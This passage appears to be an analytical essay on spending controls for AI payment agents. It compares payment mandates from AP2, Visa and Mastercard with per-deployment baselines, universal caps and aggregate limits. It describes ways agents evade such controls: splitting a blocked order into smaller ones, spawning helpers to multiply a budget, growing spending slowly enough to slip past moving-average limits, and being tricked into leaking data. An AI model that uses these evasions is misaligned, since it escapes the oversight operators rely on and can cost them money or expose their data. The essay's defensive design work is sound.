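Visa is piloting a similar scheme. Visa's *Initiate a Purchase Intent* requires every instruction to include a decline threshold (the amount above which the payment should fail) and an end time, but naming the shop is optional. Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) gives examples of customers who set limits of $100 for school supplies, $150 for running shoes and $350 for a flight. Visa compares the agent's request for card credentials with the user's instructions, and then compares the shop's charge with that request. Companies that provide agents must also meet uniform entry conditions. They must get Visa's approval, register, and have their software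 certified before it handles real payments.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) is a draft specification for the same purpose. In one example, a user requests a tennis racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. Software enforces the spending limit and the shop, but the brand, colour and size are only for information, so a $250 racket of the wrong size could pass.

| Scheme | Same for every agent | Set by the user |
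|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Ordinary code makes the checks | Amounts, total budget, payees, dates, frequency |
| Visa | Approval, registration and certification; every instruction needs an amount and an end time | The amount, the end time and, if the user wishes, the shop |
| Verifiable Intent | A lifetime of 24 hours to 30 days for permission to buy without the user present | Amount range, shops, items |

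These details may change because the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets login standards, announced in April 2026 that it would develop common standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

A mandate resembles a declared baseline because someone writes down in advance what the agent is expected to do, but software blocks a payment outside the mandate instead of flagging it for review. An operator must therefore decide separately whether limits should differ between agents and whether exceeding a limit should block an action or only raise an alert.

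### The argument for a baseline for each deployment

Suppose a company runs a research agent and a payroll agent.

| Normal activity | Research agent | Payroll agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $5 a day on articles | $400,000 on one day a month |
| Payees | Dozens of publishers | 80 employees |
| Web pages read | 3,000 a day | None |

A cap that lets both agents work has to allow at least $400,000 and 3,000 web pages a day. The research agent could then spend 80,000 times its normal amount. The payroll agent could visit 500 websites and stay well within the cap, even if someone had tricked it into sending salary data to one of them. With a baseline for each deployment, the research agent's first $100 day and the payroll agent's first web page would stand out.

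A limit on amount also doesn't check what a payment is for. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a company card's limit and still exceed its authority. If a company approves a renewal with a named supplier and the agent buys from a cheaper seller instead, the approval doesn't cover that purchase, even though it saves money. Many companies already use other checks besides amount limits for payments made by people. In a survey PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers said they required two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments.

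PYMNTS argues for more precise permission, not for learning from past behaviour. The case for learned profiles comes mainly from security research, such as Liu and colleagues' study. Even within that research, Shavit's results favoured the written task over learned profiles as a defence against planted instructions.

A company can also set a different cap for each type of job, such as one for a payroll agent and another for a research agent. This works well for a few types of job and doesn't require learning each agent's normal activity. It works less well for 500 different deployments, because whoever sets the caps will probably give most of them the same high limit.

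People also make mistakes when they enter limits. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one program writes a limit in cents and another reads it as dollars, a $200 cap becomes a $20,000 cap. The operator could catch this by questioning any new cap that is hundreds of times higher than the agent's baseline spending.

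### The argument for universal caps

For agents, as for bank customers, a universal cap works from the start and doesn't adapt to bad behaviour. It can also block an action before any harm occurs.

Under the principle "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", AP2 argues that payments should rest on proof of what the user decided, because a language model's output is ambiguous and can be wrong. The principle concerns users' instructions, not monitoring. It still counts against relying on learned limits alone, because a historical baseline is an inference about what the operator would accept, based on what the operator has not yet objected to.

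Bernstein's *Verifiable spending mandates* describes an open-source tool built around fixed permissions. The operator signs a list of allowed tool calls and a spending cap for each task, and the tool refuses any proposed action that includes a call not on the list.

A cap also limits the damage when an agent has been compromised or secretly modified. Hawkins (2026), in *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents*, warns that such an agent can still prove its identity if it holds the right digital key, and proposes that agents also prove they are running the software that was reviewed. Without that proof, a signed mandate doesn't show whether the agent has been changed, but the mandate's budget still limits how much the agent can spend. A baseline might reveal the change, but only if the agent starts to behave differently.

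The main objection to universal caps is that a cap high enough for the busiest agent gives all the others a lot of room. Agents may also work around a cap without bad intent. An agent with a $200 limit that can't place a $210 order might try two $105 orders to finish its task. The operator therefore needs to limit total spending as well as each payment, as a bank does.

Payment companies treat the two approaches as compatible. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* reports that Visa lets users preset dollar limits and also applies the fraud models it developed for other card payments. Fourez (2026) of Mastercard writes in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that merchants can assess whether an autonomous purchase needs further confirmation. In both schemes, a purchase within the user's limits may still face further checks.

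### An example with 500 deployments

Suppose a company has 500 deployments that each normally spend $10 a day, or $5,000 in total, and each has a universal cap of $200 a day. If an update introduces a fault that makes every agent buy as much as it can, the company could lose $100,000 a day without any agent exceeding its cap. If software instead blocked each deployment at three times its baseline, or $30 a day, the agents could spend at most $15,000 a day.

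This protection depends on the software blocking the purchases. If it only sends an alert at $30, the agents can keep spending up to $200 before anyone reads it.

The choice also depends on how the company calculates the baseline. Suppose the limit is three times the average daily spending over the previous seven days, and the software includes the faulty agents' spending in that average. The limit is $30 on the first day and about $39 on the second. If nobody fixes the fault, the limit passes $200 on the eighth day, and from then on only the universal cap restrains spending.

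Slow growth is harder to detect. If an agent's spending grows by 2% a day, its spending after n days is:

daily spending = $10 × 1.02^n

Each day's spending is only about 8% above the average of the previous seven days, so a moving limit of three times that average never blocks it. After 90 days, the agent spends about $59 a day, nearly six times the original amount. If all 500 deployments grow like this, they will have spent about $810,000 more than normal by then. Each deployment reaches the $200 cap only after about 151 days.

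If the company fixes the limit at $30 and raises it only when someone approves a new baseline, the growing agent reaches that limit after about 55 days. Someone then has to decide whether the growth is legitimate.

The company could also limit all 500 deployments to a combined $8,000 a day. The next table shows how each limit would perform on its own.

| Problem | $200 cap for each | Fixed $30 limit for each | Three times the last seven days' average | $8,000 limit for all together |
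|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every deployment spends as much as it can | $100,000 a day | $15,000 a day | $15,000 on the first day, then more | $8,000 a day |
| One deployment tries to spend $150 a day | Allows it | Stops it at $30 | Stops it at $30 on the first day, then allows more | Allows it |
| Every deployment spends $25 a day | Allows $12,500 a day | Allows $12,500 a day | Allows $12,500 a day | Stops it at $8,000 |
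| Every deployment's spending grows by 2% a day | Stops the growth after about 151 days | Stops it after about 55 days | Never stops it | Stops it after about 23 days |

Using both the fixed $30 limit and the $8,000 total makes it possible to detect one faulty agent among 500, which the total would miss, and a modest increase in all of them, which the individual limits would miss.

The $200 cap is still useful because it covers new deployments that have no baseline yet and stays in force if someone enters the wrong baseline or a software fault raises the individual limits.

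### Total limits for small actions that add up

The combined spending of many deployments can show a change that is too small to notice in any one of them. Suppose each deployment's daily spending has a standard deviation of $4. If the deployments vary independently, high days at some cancel out low days at others, and the standard deviation of the total is:

$4 × √500 ≈ $89

An extra 60 cents a day wouldn't stand out for one agent, but across all 500 it adds $300, which is more than three standard deviations of the total. The deployments won't be fully independent, because a public holiday or a supplier's price rise affects many of them at once. The company should therefore measure the total's variation directly. It could set an alert slightly above the normal range and block spending only at a much higher level, such as $8,000.

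Small payments may also get fewer checks. In another study that PYMNTS cites, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity signals for high-value or high-risk payments. A fault that spreads $50,000 over thousands of $5 purchases might never trigger such a check.

When an agent has a separate budget for each payee, adding a payee can increase its total spending without anyone approving a larger amount. With a limit of $1,000 a month for each payee, going from three payees to four would raise the agent's possible spending from $3,000 to $4,000. For this reason, Dakota, whose software lets agents make payments in digital dollars, requires operators who add a payee to an existing mandate to have a total limit on the amount or number of payments.

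An agent that starts other agents can multiply its budget in the same way. If each agent has a $200 daily cap, one that starts ten helpers could spend an extra $2,000 a day through them. The current version of AP2 does not cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another. An operator who allows helpers should make them share the budget of the agent that started them.

A total limit is harder to enforce than an individual one because many agents may try to spend at the same moment. Suppose the 500 deployments have spent $7,900 of their $8,000, and 50 of them each check the balance before making a $10 purchase. All 50 see $100 left and pay, bringing the total to $8,400. To prevent this, the software has to reserve the money when it approves a purchase, before the payment goes through. runcycles' *Cycles Protocol*, a small open-source project, is designed to stop agents from authorising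 more than a policy allows, even when dozens run at once. Dakota also counts scheduled payments against the budget for the period in which they fall due.

A shared budget creates the risk that a few faulty agents will use it up and stop the rest. Normal spending leaves $3,000 of the $8,000 limit unused. If the only individual limit is the $200 cap, 16 faulty agents can use up that money, but it would take 150 with individual limits of $30.

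The same reasoning applies to things other than money. If each of 500 agents may copy 200 customer records a day, together they can copy 100,000. If each sends one request a second to a small company's website, the site gets 500 a second and may stop working. The operator should set a total limit for each resource the agents share, such as a bank account, a database or a supplier's website.

### How far the banking comparison holds

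Reviewing activity afterwards, as banks usually do, may be too slow for agents. Suppose each of the 500 faulty agents buys a $2 item every three seconds. They all reach the $200 cap within five minutes, and the company has spent $100,000 before anyone opens an alert. An enforced limit of $30 stops each agent after 45 seconds.

Some of an agent's actions are also harder to undo than a payment. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, and a cardholder can dispute a charge, but nobody can recall customer data that an agent has posted on a public website. The operator should require approval for every such action, which amounts to a cap of zero on unapproved ones. This may not be very burdensome, since so few of the actions in Anthropic's data appeared irreversible.

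Pausing an agent is easier than refusing a customer. A person who loses a bank account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent, as the difficulties of the Dutch mosques suggest on a larger scale. An agent has no such needs, and its operator can pause it, read the log and restart it an hour later. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the bank blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, which is a much broader refusal than pausing one agent. Those customers can still use their cards themselves. Honest café owners would have no such alternative if the bank refused to serve any café because some launder money.

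However, pausing an agent can harm the people who depend on it. If the company pauses its payroll agent on payday, 80 employees may not get paid. The operator should plan for this, for example by having someone ready to run the payroll by hand. Otherwise, managers will hesitate to pause the agent when they should.

An operator usually has better incentives than a bank to set sensible spending limits, because it loses its own money when an agent overspends. But if an agent leaks customers' data or overloads another company's website, the operator may suffer only part of the harm, much as a bank suffers only part of the harm from laundering it misses. Operators are therefore more likely to set loose limits on data and messages than on money.

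The comparison with banks holds best when activity changes slowly, because an agent and a launderer can both avoid detection by a moving average by increasing their activity a little at a time.

### Matching limits to conditions

If a deployment meets several conditions in the next table that support different choices, the operator should give priority to whether an action can be undone. For example, a payroll agent with a long history and a single repetitive task would suit a baseline, but it should still need approval before paying a new account because the money may be impossible to recover.

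| Condition | Use | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| The action can't be undone | Cap | Block it until a person approves |
| The action is easy to undo | Baseline | Let it go ahead and review unusual cases afterwards |
| The deployment has little history, or its model has just changed | Cap | Start with a low cap and raise it as evidence accumulates |
| The deployment has a long and stable history | Both | Set a close limit from an approved baseline and a higher cap that never adjusts itself |
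| The agent repeats one task | Baseline | Flag small departures, since normal activity varies little |
| The agent does many different tasks | Both | Use a written purpose and a budget for each task, with a cap on the total |
| The agent acts faster than people can review | Both | Have software block actions at the limits, not just send alerts |
| The agent acts slowly enough for a person to step in | Baseline | Send an alert before the next important action |
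| There are only a few deployments | Both | Have a person set each cap and approve each baseline |
| Many deployments share a model, a budget or a supplier | Both | Calculate individual limits from baselines and add a total limit for all the deployments |
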